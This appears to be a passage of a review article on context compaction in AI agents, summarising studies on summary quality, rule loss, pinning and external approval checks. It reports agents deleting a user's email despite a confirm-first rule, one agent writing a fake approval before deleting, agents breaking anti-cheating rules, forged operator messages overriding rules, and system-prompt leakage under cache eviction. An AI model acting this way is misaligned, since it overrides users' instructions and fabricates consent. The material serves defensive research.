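These tests favour blanking because coding tools produce a lot of text that the agent can read again. The expense-report agent gained much more from a summary, probably because its earlier entries were harder to recover. In *MedicalHarness* (2026), with a small window and summaries switched off, the history overflowed in 67 of 72 medical web tasks for one model and 48 of 65 for another. Their outcome scores fell by 0.39 and 0.17.

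### Why search suffers and coding recovers

In *CompAct-Bench*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested how well 12 models summarise an agent's history. They collected 200 tasks that an agent had solved in all three trial runs. They interrupted a successful run of each task a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through, and had one of the 12 models shorten the history to a tenth of its length. The same agent then continued from the summary, with the system prompt and the task kept word for word. It could take no more actions than the original run had left.

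The agent completed 56.7% of the tasks on average, and 68.5% with summaries by Claude Opus 5, the best of the 12. The timing of the cut had opposite effects on web searches and coding. The last two columns give coding results without a summary, starting from either the files as the agent left them or the original files.

| Cut after | Search | Coding | Coding, no summary | Coding, no summary, original files |
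|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% of the run | 52.9% | 64.0% | 66.7% | 48.5% |
| 50% | 42.6% | 72.7% | 58.1% | 35.5% |
| 75% | 34.6% | 86.1% | 71.9% | 15.6% |

A coding agent can recover more of its progress from its files when its context is cut later in the task. A search agent's evidence and the candidates it has ruled out exist only in its context, so a summary made later has to preserve more of them.

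The early coding cuts are less informative than they look. The average history at that point was only 2,300 tokens, so the summary was limited to about 230 tokens, which may be why it did no better than no summary. Each stage also used different tasks, with only about 26 search tasks per stage.

The drop from 100% to 56.7% probably overstates the harm from summarising. An agent that has solved a task three times can still fail on the fourth attempt, especially with a limit on its actions. Comparisons between the 12 models that wrote the summaries avoid this problem, because the tasks, agent and action limits were the same for each.

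### Checking a summary before relying on it

Slipstream, a system by Chen, Pan and colleagues, tests each summary against what the agent does next. Normally the agent waits while a model writes the summary, but Slipstream lets it continue with the full context for about two steps of a web search or four steps of coding. A judge, which can be the same model, then checks whether the summary supports the same plan and contains the facts that the agent used in those steps. If not, the system repairs the summary before the agent switches to it.

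In one example from Chen, Pan and colleagues, an agent was looking for a first name that two people shared, and its candidates were Tom, Declan and Brian. The summary listed only Declan and Brian. The agent then investigated Declan and never returned to Tom, which was the right answer. Omissions like this accounted for roughly 90% of the failures the researchers attributed to summaries.

The method raised the success rate in all 12 combinations of model, task type and threshold tested. It gained 2.6 to 8.8 points on SWE-bench Verified and 1.3 to 4.6 points on web searches, and tasks finished 11.3% to 39.7% sooner. In a separate coding test, letting the agent continue without the judge saved time but barely changed accuracy, so the judge's checks account for the gain in success.

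These results come from models with 9 and 36 billion weights. In the coding tests, the harness summarised at only 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, so the benefit may differ for a stronger model with a much longer context. The judge also looks only a few steps ahead, so it would probably miss the loss of a fact or standing instruction that first matters 30 steps later.

Semenov and Dorofeev avoid summarizing the whole history. They ran all 89 command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0 in one session with a budget of 80,000 tokens. GPT-5.4 solved 68.25% of them, compared with 68.40% when each task had its own session. But the tasks are independent, so the agent loses little by forgetting earlier ones, and a harness that deleted each finished task might have done just as well.

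The Linux kernel case study is more relevant, because later tasks built on earlier ones. After the first task, the run with ordinary summaries had lost details of the code and had to search for them again, while the run with structured eviction still had them. Across three software projects, structured eviction cost 23% less. However, each method was run only once per project, and the structured run later got stuck in a loop while setting up an emulator and needed human help.

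### Training a model on its own summaries

Most models are trained to complete tasks with an unbroken history. Li, Hou and colleagues instead trained GLM-4.5-Air on runs in which summaries repeatedly replaced the history. They used reinforcement learning and rewarded the summaries as well as the actions. The trained model solved 66.4% of a 200-task sample from SWE-bench Verified and 26.2% of Terminal-Bench 2.0, which was 6.6 and 4.9 percentage points more than the base model solved with summaries.

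We can split the first gain into parts by comparing the versions they tested, all with summaries switched on:

| Training of GLM-4.5-Air | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the base model | 59.8% | 21.3% |
| On uncut runs | 62.5% | 23.6% |
| On summarised runs, rewarding actions only | 64.5% | 21.7% |
| On summarised runs, rewarding actions and summaries | 66.4% | 26.2% |

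On SWE-bench Verified, ordinary training accounts for 2.7 points of the 6.6-point gain. This split is approximate because each step in the table is about as large as the variation between runs. The 4.9-point gain on Terminal-Bench amounts to about four tasks. For a smaller model, training on uncut runs lowered its SWE-bench Verified score with summaries from 50.5% to 48.2%, while the full method raised it to 56.0%.

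OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 and said that it no longer measured coding ability well. According to The Decoder's article *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, at least 59.4% of the 138 problems that OpenAI examined had tests that reject correct solutions. OpenAI had picked problems that models often failed, so the share in the whole set may be lower. It also found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems. Comparisons between methods on the same model are safer than absolute scores, but a model that has memorised a fix depends less on its context, which could hide the harm from a bad cut.

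Jiang and colleagues add a more direct training signal with RECAP, which penalises the model when its choices after a summary differ from those it would have made with the full history. On search questions, the trained 4-billion-weight model scored 62.8% with a 32K window, 1.0 point below a version trained and tested with a 128K window and no summaries. Before training, the gap was 8.5 points. On SWE-bench Verified, however, the gap hardly changed, going from 4.0 points to 4.4.

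### When to cut and how much to keep

Semenov and Dorofeev report that harnesses often summarise when the window is 70% to 90% full. With a large window, this may be well past the point where accuracy starts to fall. According to Chen, Pan and colleagues, Anthropic recommends compacting at 5,000 to 20,000 tokens for some workloads and 50,000 to 100,000 for more complex ones. These figures are starting points for testing, because cutting too early can slow the agent down. When Semenov and Dorofeev lowered their budget to around 50,000 tokens, accuracy held up, but tasks took up to twice as long because the agent kept re-exploring code it had already read. Budgets above 120,000 tokens cost more without improving accuracy.

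Summarisation has to start while there is still room for the summary and the next reply. Li, Hou and colleagues summarise when fewer than 10,240 tokens remain, which is also the length of the longest reply they allow. It is better to summarise at the end of a subtask than in the middle, because an agent that has just fixed a bug needs less detail than one still comparing possible causes. *CTXAgent* instructs its agent to compact at the end of subtasks.

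A longer summary isn't necessarily better. Jiang and colleagues' best version for search wrote summaries averaging 709 in length, while another version averaged 1,788 and scored 6.1 points lower. In Li, Hou and colleagues' tests, by contrast, summaries grew longer and more detailed as training improved the model. Performance also depends on which model writes the summary. The same agent scored between 49.0% and 55.5% on SWE-bench Verified with three different summarising models.

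Specifying what a summary should contain makes more sense than setting a very tight length limit. A useful summary includes the goal, finished work, exact file names and error messages, options the agent has ruled out, and the next step. It also marks guesses as guesses. Chen, Chen and colleagues found that summaries in failed runs often presented an unconfirmed idea as settled. This was more common when the agent stopped early than when it ran out of actions. In our example session, repeating a step adds 3,000 tokens, so making the summary 1,000 tokens longer saves space if it prevents even one repeat.

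The full transcript and the original tool outputs should go into storage outside the context. A search agent should also write its evidence, sources and rejected candidates to a file as it works, so that its progress survives a cut, as a coding agent's does. But *MarkovSim* (2026) notes that external memory helps only if the agent retrieves the right item at the right time. A short index kept in the context, with one line per stored item, makes that more likely.

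### Noticing repeated work

An agent that has lost something important often repeats work. In the failed runs that Chen, Chen and colleagues examined, repetition was 18.2 percentage points more common when the summary had left out something critical. An agent with enough time may find the information again, so success rates can hide the problem, as they did with the 50,000-token budget.

*TRACER* (2026), which learns how much output to keep from each tool, tracks how often the agent calls a tool again. A harness can do something similar by recording the name and arguments of every tool call and counting exact repeats before and after each cut. The count should exclude calls that make sense to repeat, such as running the tests after an edit or rereading a file that has changed. If repeats increase after a cut, the harness can put the stored output back into the context. If it keeps having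 to restore the same kind of output, the engineer should cut less of it in future.

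## Keeping instructions in force after the context is cut

In February 2026 Summer Yue, an AI alignment director at Meta, posted that her email agent, the open-source personal assistant OpenClaw, had started deleting her inbox although she had told it to confirm before acting. She said the size of the inbox had triggered compaction and the agent lost her instruction in the process. Accounts differ on whether it deleted emails or only targeted them. Yue's post describes deletion, while Wang and colleagues, who modelled their inbox experiment on the incident, write that the agent "reportedly began deleting emails". Agents also break rules that are still in their context, so her explanation could be confirmed only by checking the summary from which the agent continued.

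The experiment shows that such a loss can happen. Wang and colleagues used OpenClaw's compaction prompt, known as Pi. The prompt includes a section for the model to fill in with the user's constraints and preferences, yet the summary lacked the rule in 75 of the 100 sessions. This is weaker evidence than 100 separate summaries would provide, because they made only 20 summaries and continued from each one five times, with slightly different wordings of "continue". The 75 sessions therefore correspond to 15 summaries.

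### From 0% to 30% violations

Chen's *Governance Decay*, a preprint from June 2026, measures how often a lost rule leads to a forbidden action. In each episode, an early message states a rule, a long stretch of harmless work follows, and then the user asks for something that would break the rule. The request contains everything the agent needs, so a refusal can't come from missing information. The agent must answer with a single tool call, and a program checks it for the forbidden effect, such as sending to a recipient outside the company's domain.

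Chen ran nine tasks three times on each of seven models under seven conditions, for a total of 1,323 episodes. Three of the conditions give the main result, as the percentage of episodes with a violation:

| Model | No rule given | Rule visible | After compaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 37 | 0 | 59 |
| GLM-5.1 | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48 | 0 | 30 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 48 | 0 | 59 |
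| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33 | 0 | 19 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 56 | 0 | 41 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 63 | 0 | 4 |
| All seven | 47 | 0 | 30 |

Without the rule, the models took the forbidden action in almost half the episodes, and they never took it when the rule was in context. Compaction undid roughly two thirds of that improvement. DeepSeek and Kimi took the forbidden action more often after compaction than when they had never received the rule. Chen suggests that the summary makes the pending task look routine while leaving out the rule. But DeepSeek took the action in 16 of 27 episodes after compaction and 10 of 27 without the rule, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

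Each cell for a single model holds only 27 episodes, so Gemini's 4% is one violation. In a second run, with five of the models and twice as many repeats, compaction raised violations by 37 percentage points (95% confidence interval 31 to 43). Repeating the same nine tasks more times makes that average more precise, but doesn't show how well it would hold for other rules.

The tasks differ widely. This is how much compaction raised violations of each rule, in percentage points over all seven models:

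| Rule | Kind | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| Write emails in English only | Organisation's own | 67 |
| No email outside the company's domain | Organisation's own | 62 |
| Send status reports through the approved channel | Organisation's own | 43 |
| No purchases above $100 | Organisation's own | 43 |
| Run database operations only in the approved region | Organisation's own | 33 |
| Don't drop production databases | Safety norm | 14 |
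| Don't read SSH keys | Safety norm | 10 |
| Don't disclose a customer's social security number | Safety norm | 0 |
| Don't disable audit logging | Safety norm | 0 |

Each figure is based on 21 episodes. Of the 57 violations after compaction, 52 broke one of the organisation's own rules. A company that tests its agent only on obviously dangerous requests could therefore see almost no change after compaction while the agent ignores most of the company's policies.

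### The summary matters more than the agent

Chen had a language model judge whether each shortened context still contained the rule. None of the 90 episodes where the rule remained ended in a violation, compared with 38% of the 315 where it was missing. (Some of these contexts came from tests of attacks, because hostile content can also make a summary drop a rule.) A keyword search for the rule, covering all seven models, gave violation rates of 1% where it remained and 43% where it was missing. The 43% is close to the 47% for models that had never received the rule, as we would expect if dropping a rule only cancels it.

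Editing the summaries gives more direct evidence. When GLM-5.1 worked from a summary without the rule, it broke the rule in 60% of episodes. When Chen put the rule back into the same summary, the rate fell to 0%.

Chen then let three models work from one another's summaries, using only the five organisational rules and 15 episodes per combination. These are the violation rates in per cent:

| Summary written by | DeepSeek acts | GLM acts | Claude acts |
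|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93 | 53 | 33 |
| GLM | 13 | 7 | 7 |
| Claude | 60 | 53 | 47 |

GLM did well in the main test because of its own summaries. When it worked from DeepSeek's summaries, it broke the rule in more than half the episodes. Violations depend more on the summariser than on the agent, but both matter. The average violation rate ranges from 9% to 60% depending on which model writes the summary, and from 29% to 55% depending on which model acts on it. Chen's conclusion that violations depend on the summariser and not on the agent therefore goes a little too far, though an engineer who can change only one of the two should change the summariser.

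The way the harness cut the context made an equally large difference. The model broke the rule in 38% of episodes when the harness kept only the recent turns, 36% when it summarised in stages, and 26% when it used an ordinary summary. Keeping the beginning and end of the context led to no violations, but only because the rule was always in the opening turn. This method would delete a rule that the user added halfway through a session.

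All these rates depend on how short the summary has to be. Cutting the limit from 300 words to 15 lowered the share of rules that survived from 88% to 23% and raised the share of episodes with a violation from 7% to 28%. Chen set a tight limit in the main test, arguing that production systems also compact aggressively. The 30% figure therefore applies to very short summaries, and a harness that allows longer ones should do better.

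Chen also tested existing agent frameworks, with 20 runs each. With DeepSeek, the violation rate was 65% in LangGraph, 95% with LangMem's summariser, and 100% in AutoGen set to keep only recent messages. DeepSeek was one of the two worst-affected models in the main test, but GLM, which had no violations there, reached 70% with LangMem. These results make it less likely that the effect is specific to Chen's own harness. Even so, *Governance Decay* is a single-author preprint with few runs per condition, so its exact percentages are less reliable than the direction of the result.

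### Longer histories and fewer surviving rules

*Lost in Context Compaction*, which Wang and colleagues first released in August 2026, tests much longer histories. They wrote 15 rules, such as "reply in bullet points only", and put each one into the first user message of 50 histories, each about 100,000 tokens long. They did this for agents using tools, long research tasks, and ordinary chat. The October revision calls the benchmark CONPACT. The table shows the percentage of rules that survived one cut.

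| What shortened the context | Tool use | Research | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping the five latest turns | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| LLMLingua-2, which deletes single tokens | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-30B, Anthropic's prompt | 2.1 | 1.1 | 3.3 |
| Gemma-4-E4B, Anthropic's prompt | 12.5 | 3.6 | 2.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b, Anthropic's prompt | 18.5 | 8.4 | 1.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b, Pi prompt | 36.3 | 19.6 | 0.0 |
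| GPT-5.4-mini, Anthropic's prompt | 53.7 | 26.0 | 28.3 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Pi prompt | 88.4 | 98.0 | 6.7 |

Wang and colleagues report that compaction keeps 17% of the rules on average. This is the unweighted average of the table's 24 figures, which range from 0% to 98%, so it doesn't describe any particular system. GPT-5.4-mini averages 50% and the other models 6%, even though its histories were more than twice as long. The choice of prompt can matter as much as the choice of model, and the prompt that kept more rules in research histories kept fewer in chat histories. Each chat history joins about 128 separate conversations, which may lead a summariser to treat a rule from the first conversation as no longer in force.

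These survival rates are far below the 88% that Chen measured with 300-word summaries, except for GPT-5.4-mini's results with the Pi prompt on tool use and research. The likely reason is the amount of text each summary had to cover. Summaries in Wang and colleagues' tests stayed at a few hundred tokens whether the history had 10,000 tokens or 100,000, so a rule in a 100,000-token history competed with about ten times as much text for space in the summary. With 10,000-token histories, the best survival rates for tool use were about 90%.

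The placement and wording of the rule also affected whether it survived. With gpt-oss-120b and the Pi prompt on tool-use histories, 36% of rules survived when placed in the first message, 57% in the middle and 80% in the last message before the cut. With Anthropic's prompt, calling the rule an important constraint raised survival from 9% to 22%. Repeating the rule in other messages also helped, though most of the gain came from the first ten repetitions. Users therefore do best to restate the rule just before compaction, but they seldom know when that will happen.

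Telling the summariser to keep the rules helps, but most are still lost. When Wang and colleagues added this instruction to Anthropic's prompt, the rules' survival rate in the chat histories rose from 1.3% to 24.8% with gpt-oss-120b and from 3.3% to 37.6% with Qwen3-30B.

### How losses compound

Because most harnesses summarise their earlier summaries, losses accumulate over a long session. If every cut keeps the same share of the rules, what remains after several cuts is

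```
share left = (share kept per cut) ^ (number of cuts)
```

A summariser that keeps 90% of the rules each time leaves 59% after five cuts and 35% after ten.

Zerhoudi, Mitrović and Granitzer (2026), in *The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory*, measured how many safety rules survive repeated compaction in 20 sets of instructions that developers had written for coding agents and published on GitHub. They asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 to halve the text five times in a row, using the compaction prompt from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. 53% of the safety rules were left after the first round and 10% after the fifth.

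If each round had kept 53% of the rules, only 4% would have remained. The later rounds must have kept about 66% each, perhaps because the first round had already removed the rules most likely to disappear. Five halvings also leave only 3% of the original length, so even a perfect summariser might not have room for every rule. When Zerhoudi and colleagues instead cut the text to a tenth of its length in one step, 24% of the rules survived. We can't tell from these figures whether five mild cuts lose more rules than one severe cut to the same length.

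Other details make the exact numbers uncertain. The five-round test covers two families of models. If a summary was too long, Zerhoudi and colleagues cut off the end before scoring it, which may have removed some rules the model had kept. Their results table gives 45% to 53% survival for four models after one round, but their limitations section gives 19% to 42%.

A rule can also remain in the context but become weaker. The automatic check looked for a rule's key words. Two people read a sample by hand and judged that 28% of the passages the check had counted as preserved were weaker than the original, usually because a qualifier was missing. For example, if "never delete customer records without written approval" becomes "be careful when deleting records", the rule still covers deletion but no longer requires the agent to get written approval.

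In Chen's tests, repeated compaction showed up in behaviour as well. Violations rose from 0% before the first cut to 78% after four.

*CliffCompaction* (2026) proposes a way for coding agents to avoid summarising summaries. Each cut summarises only the turns since the previous cut and discards the earlier summary. Older information survives only through its influence on the agent's later work. This may be enough for a program's design, because the agent keeps returning to it. But a rule given in the first hour and not mentioned since could be lost at the second cut, so a harness that uses this method has to store standing instructions separately.

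### Uneven losses in the KV cache

When software evicts entries from the KV cache, the text of every instruction remains, but the model may follow one instruction and ignore another. In *The Pitfalls of KV Cache Compression*, Chen and colleagues tested five eviction policies on Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 14B. When a prompt contained several instructions, some kinds lost their effect much sooner than others. For example, the models nearly always answered in the requested language when eviction was light, but compliance fell quickly as more entries were evicted.

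The main test paired a secrecy order with an ordinary directive and measured leakage, the share of the directive's text that reappears in the model's reply when a user asks for the instructions. With little eviction, the model follows the secrecy order and leakage is low. With moderate eviction, it has lost the order but can still repeat the directive, so leakage peaks. With almost everything evicted, it has lost the directive too and cannot reveal it. Testing only at the highest compression could therefore make the system look secure, much as a badly pruned model looks safe because it produces gibberish.

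Part of the problem is that most policies evicted far more of the secrecy order, which came first, than of the directive. When Chen and colleagues put the secrecy order last, compliance with the directive deteriorated quickly instead. But evicting evenly from both is not enough, since K-Norm, which came closest to doing so, often kept the wrong tokens and performed poorly on both instructions.

They tried two repairs. One protects hand-picked words of the secrecy order from eviction. The other, which they call fair eviction, gives each instruction a share of the cache in proportion to its length. If the order has 60 tokens, the directive has 140, and the cache has room for 100, the policy keeps 30 tokens of the order and 70 of the directive. They scored both repairs by averaging the gain in following the directive and the reduction in leakage, each on a scale from 0 to 1. With the policy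 that keeps only the first few and the latest tokens, fair eviction scored 0.22 on Llama and 0.18 on Qwen. With the other four policies it scored at most 0.05, and some of those scores are within the margin of error.

Both models are fairly old and small, and the tests compressed a fixed system prompt before the conversation began. In a running conversation, the software would also have to find where each instruction begins and ends, which would make either repair harder to apply.

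### What length does without any deletion

A rule can also weaken while its full text remains in the context. Gamage (2026), as discussed by Chen, found that rules against doing something lose force as a conversation gets longer, while rules that require something hold up. Hadeliya and colleagues reported in 2025 that refusals become unstable in agents with long contexts. If length explains most of the violations, protecting rules from deletion would prevent few of them.

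Wang and colleagues' results allow a comparison of the two effects. They gave models four versions of a tool-use history, each followed by a request that tested the rule. Most tests offered two possible responses, so a model that ignored the rule would comply by chance about half the time. In one test, which used six of the 15 rules, gpt-oss-120b could answer freely or call tools. The table gives the percentage of responses that followed the rule.

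| Context | gpt-oss-120b, free answers | gpt-oss-120b, two options | Qwen3-30B, two options | Gemma-4-E4B, two options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history, no rule | 27.8 | 46.1 | 44.5 | 37.9 |
| Full history, rule at its start | 73.4 | 65.1 | 45.7 | 39.3 |
| Summary of that history | 31.8 | 58.5 | 59.8 | 45.8 |
| Summary with the rule added after it | 99.7 | 98.3 | 99.9 | 99.4 |

A long history and compaction can both reduce compliance. When gpt-oss-120b answered freely, it followed the rule almost every time if the rule came right after a short summary, but only 73% of the time if the rule came at the start of an intact history. Deleting the rule through compaction lowered compliance by another 42 points, a larger drop than length had caused, and brought it almost to the level of a model that had never received the rule. When the same model chose between two options, length had the larger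 effect, lowering compliance by 33 points, while compaction lowered it by only 7.

A rule at the start of 100,000 tokens had almost no effect on the two smaller models, so compaction could not weaken that effect much further. These models complied more often after compaction, presumably because the few rules that survived were now easy to find. Comparing only the second and third rows for these models would make compaction appear to protect instructions.

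The cleanest test of deletion compares the same summary with and without the rule, because nothing else changes. Chen ran this test on GLM-5.1, and including the rule reduced violations from 60% to 0%. Chen also found no violations when GLM had the rule in an uncut history, but that history was only 5,900 tokens long, so this rules out an effect of length only for short sessions. A similarly clean test of length would keep the rule in the same position relative to the request and vary the amount of other text. Wang and colleagues' last row changes both length and position, so some of the improvement may come from placing the rule next to the request.

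In practice, a rule needs to survive the cut and also be near the end of the context when the agent acts.

### System messages and pinning

The simplest protection is to put the rule in a part of the context that the harness doesn't cut, such as the system message. Chen tested three models on the five organisational tasks, delivering the same rules in four ways before compaction. Compaction didn't raise the violation rate when the rule was in the system message, but raised it by 50 percentage points when the rule was a user's instruction, by 45 when it came from stored memory and by 33 when it came from a tool's output.

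Many harnesses work this way. *Compaction*, a page in the documentation for the UK AI Security Institute's testing software Inspect, describes a summary method that preserves the system and input messages and replaces the rest of the conversation. This protects rules given at the start. But a user often can't edit the system message, and an instruction like Yue's could also come an hour into the session.

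Pinning extends the protection to those later rules, because the harness stores them apart from the history and restores them after every cut. In Chen's version, it also checks that the shortened context still contains the rule. Applied to the inbox example, the context after compaction would look like this:

```
system message
summary: "Ten promotional emails found. User wants a tidy inbox."
pinned rule: "Don't act until I tell you to."
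latest turns
```

Chen measured a violation rate of 0% in all seven models with pinning. The pinned text averaged about 47 tokens, less than 0.5% of a 10,000-token history. Putting the relevant rule among 15 unrelated ones did not make it less effective.

Pinning a rule could make an agent too cautious, so Chen also tested seven permitted actions, such as emailing a colleague inside the company or buying something below the limit. Three models wrongly refused 1% of these actions when the rule was pinned and 10% when it was in an uncut history, and completed the rest. With 84 episodes in each condition, the difference is only about eight refusals, but there is no sign here that pinning interferes with permitted actions.

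The 0% is not a guarantee. Chen's agents acted once, soon after the cut, whereas the agent in Wang and colleagues' inbox test kept working for many turns. In that test, the agent still made unauthorised deletions in 13 of 100 sessions when the rule was repeated once after compaction. In one session, it wrote a statement that resembled the user's approval and then deleted an email. In another, it called the deletion tool while asking for confirmation, and went on to delete eight emails.

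Pinning can also fail when the context contains a forged message from the operator. Violations rose from 0% to 17% when a recent message of this kind withdrew the rule. Labelling the pinned rule as one that conversation and tool output could not override reduced the rate only to 10%. Genuine and forged instructions reach the model as the same kind of text, and Chen concludes that real changes to a rule have to arrive through a channel outside the context.

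### Finding the rules to pin

A harness can pin only the rules it has identified. Developers can mark their rules in advance, but users mix theirs with everything else they type. Wang and colleagues therefore run a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, on each user message to check whether it contains an instruction that would still apply if the user moved on to an unrelated question several turns later. If so, the model adds the instruction to a list, which the harness appends to every summary.

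This method kept 90% to 95% of the rules in the three kinds of history and raised compliance from about 54% to between 93% and 96%. Processing a whole history took at most about 13 seconds. The extractor was least reliable on rules about actions, such as not sending messages without approval, keeping 88% of them overall and 83% in chat. Losing these rules is also likely to do the most damage. As Wang and colleagues describe it, the extractor adds rules and skips duplicates but doesn't remove any, so a harness also needs a way to remove rules that the user withdraws.

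A rule can also be hard to recognise because it is phrased as a statement of fact. Zerhoudi and colleagues point out that "the patient is allergic to penicillin" forbids certain prescriptions without using "never" or "must". GPT-5.4-mini recognised only 62% of the rules they had phrased this way, but 90% when they asked whether some action could become unsafe if the line were missing. About half the safety sentences they sampled from drug labels are phrased as statements, so rules of this kind are normal for medical agents.

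The paper's own system, Knowledge Triage, sorts each line of an agent's instructions into one of five types, then copies rules and procedures word for word and shortens the rest. If the rules alone exceed the space available, it reports the result as unsafe instead of silently dropping some. It kept 100% of the rules when halving the text and 96% over five rounds. But the scoring counts only lines that a classifier had labelled as rules, so copying those lines almost guarantees a near-perfect score.

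Their medical test is more informative because it checks what the agent does. Across 200 scenarios, an ordinary summary by Sonnet kept 81% of the warnings, and the agent acted correctly in 92.5% of scenarios. Knowledge Triage kept 95.5% of the warnings, and the agent acted correctly in 97%, about the same as with the full text (96.5%). The ordinary summary lost about a fifth of the warnings but scored only four points below the full text, perhaps because the model already knew many of them from training, which would not be true of a hospital's own rules.

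### Checks outside the model

The remedies so far all depend on the model reading a rule and obeying it. For actions that are hard or impossible to undo, the harness can enforce the rule itself. In the inbox experiment, the harness carried out the model's requests to delete email without any check. With an approval check, it would hold each request until the user pressed a button, and it would store that approval outside the context. Summarising the context could not remove the rule, and text written by the model could not count as the user's consent. The mail would have stayed in the inbox in all 30 sessions with unauthorised deletions after compaction, and also in the 13 where the agent had just reread the rule.

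The same approach suits many organisational rules. Chen's grading program already detects an outside email address or a purchase above $100 in a tool call. A harness could run similar code before carrying out each call and refuse any call that breaks a rule.

Some rules are difficult to enforce this way and still need pinning. One of Wang and colleagues' rules is to cite primary sources in preference to secondary ones, and no simple check of a tool call could determine whether the model had done so. A check also has to cover every route to the same result. If an email agent has a command line as well as a deletion tool, and only the deletion tool is checked, the agent can still delete the mailbox file from the command line.

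## Testing agents on long tasks that carry state

A check outside the model can block forbidden actions, but engineers still need a stateful task to find out how often the agent attempts them and what else it forgets after its context is cut.

Chen, Pan and colleagues describe an agent's working state as its observations, constraints, partial progress and unresolved subgoals. An agent that spends an afternoon buying office equipment could have all four. For example, it has found that one supplier is out of keyboards, its user has told it not to spend more than $100 on any item, it has placed three of five orders, and it still has to find a monitor. The agent can also look up the three orders in the shop's records, but the spending limit is recorded only in the conversation.

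A one-turn test would put the limit and a request for a $140 keyboard in the same prompt, so the agent would have no chance to lose track of the limit between them. The test would also miss an agent that orders the same keyboard twice because it has forgotten the first order. Models do well on tests like this. In Chen's *Governance Decay*, none broke a rule that was still in a short, uncut context.

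### Long benchmarks with the context cut

Salle and colleagues tested whether compaction hurts capable models on long tasks. They ran the models in one harness, the open-source coding agent OpenCode, on three benchmarks. In PaperBench, the agent writes code to reproduce a machine-learning paper. In ProgramBench, it rebuilds a command-line program from an executable copy and the documentation. In PostTrainBench, it has ten hours and one GPU to improve a small language model.

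They varied the number of tokens at which the harness compacted the context. Lower thresholds led to more cuts, though the number differed widely between models. These are the average compactions per run:

| Threshold | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160,000 tokens | 4.9 | 15.1 | 27.7 |
| 260,000 tokens | 3.2 | 4.2 | 1.9 |
| 380,000 tokens | 0.7 | 2.0 | 0.8 |

The threshold had no measurable effect on the scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which both have windows of about a million tokens. GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model with a 400,000-token window, scored about 0.60 on PaperBench at thresholds of 260,000 and above, but only 0.38 at 160,000. Its ProgramBench scores stayed flat. The PostTrainBench scores varied too much to support any conclusion. A fourth model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, compacted about once per run even at the lowest threshold, so we can learn little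 from its results.

Salle and colleagues also compared five ways of cutting the context at 160,000 tokens, and none did better than having the model write its own summary. Blanking old tool outputs before summarising gave similar PaperBench scores. Some effects differed between models, so a method validated on one model has to be tested again on the next. Deleting the model's earlier reasoning lowered GPT-5.4's score from 0.59 to 0.43 but didn't hurt GPT-5.3-Codex or Claude Opus 4.6. When Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, wrote the summaries, GPT-5.4 again fell to 0.43 and GPT-5.3-Codex fell from 0.38 to 0.18, while Claude Opus 4.6 stayed within the margin of error.

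Saving the full history to a file, where the agent could reread it, didn't help either. GPT-5.3-Codex scored about 0.24 with this method.

The experiments are small (three papers, two programs, and two runs per task and setting), so they could miss a moderate effect. The scores exclude runs that produced no valid submission. Salle and colleagues report those failures separately and find no method that was consistently worse.

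They attribute the stable scores to these benchmarks being "compaction-friendly". The goal stays the same, no user adds instructions halfway, and most of the agent's progress is in files. They contrast this with a result by Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, in which an agent built on GPT-5 with compaction scored 70.5 on a search benchmark but 0.1 on OOLONG-Pairs, where the answer depends on almost every line of the input. A stable score on a coding benchmark is therefore poor evidence that an agent will cope when the information it needs is only in its context.

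### Rules lost while the scores held

ProgramBench also has three rules against cheating. The agent must not copy the original program's source or executable, must not use the internet, and must write an original implementation. The rules are in the first user message, so they stay in the context after compaction only if the summary restates them. The summary prompt asked for constraints that should persist.

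Salle and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 check each summary for the rules:

| Model | Rules missing, out of three | Summaries missing all three |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.51 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.76 | 25% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 2.73 | 80% |

One of the researchers labelled 110 summaries without seeing the judge's answers, and the two sets of labels mostly matched. Where they differed, the judge had usually counted a rule as kept when the researcher had not, so the true losses may be slightly higher.

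Summaries were missing an average of 0.92 rules across models after the first compaction, 1.93 after the tenth and 2.65 after the thirtieth. Salle and colleagues attribute the increase to models summarizing earlier summaries. The changing mix of models probably also contributes. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged about six compactions at most, so the later summaries come mainly from the GPT models, which lost more rules from the start.

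It is much less clear that losing the rules led to cheating. Of the 12 Claude runs that broke a rule on the two main programs, 10 did so before the first compaction, when the full instructions were still in the context. The GPT models mostly broke rules after a summary had dropped them, but their summaries nearly always dropped some rules.

For a fairer comparison, Salle and colleagues used only the 60 runs with no violation before the first compaction. For each rule, they checked whether the agent broke it between one compaction and the next. Agents broke a rule missing from the summary in 23 of 3,940 cases (0.6%) and a rule still in the summary in 3 of 1,040 (0.3%). The difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.33). All 26 violations involved internet access.

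These rates are far below the 30% in *Governance Decay* because Chen ended every episode with a request that would break the rule, while an agent in ProgramBench may go through many compactions without any reason to use the internet. A low violation rate may therefore mean only that agents rarely had a reason to break the rule.

Salle and colleagues also rescored the ProgramBench and PostTrainBench runs, giving zero to any that broke a rule. The ordinary scores stayed within 0.07 of the average for each task, regardless of how many compactions a run had. The rescored results fell from 0.03 below the average with no compaction to 0.28 below it with 32 or more. This decline shows how much rule-breaking ordinary scores can miss, but it doesn't isolate the effect of compaction, because runs with more compactions are also longer and give the agent more opportunities to cheat.

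### What survived in 44 real sessions

Salle and colleagues used SWE-chat, a collection of real conversations between programmers and coding agents, to study sessions where a user does give instructions along the way. They sampled 44 sessions with at least one compaction. A language model extracted 269 constraints that the users had stated and that still applied, and a judge then looked for each one in the next summary.

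The summaries kept 81% of the constraints, but the losses depended heavily on the type:

| Constraint | Example | Share lost |
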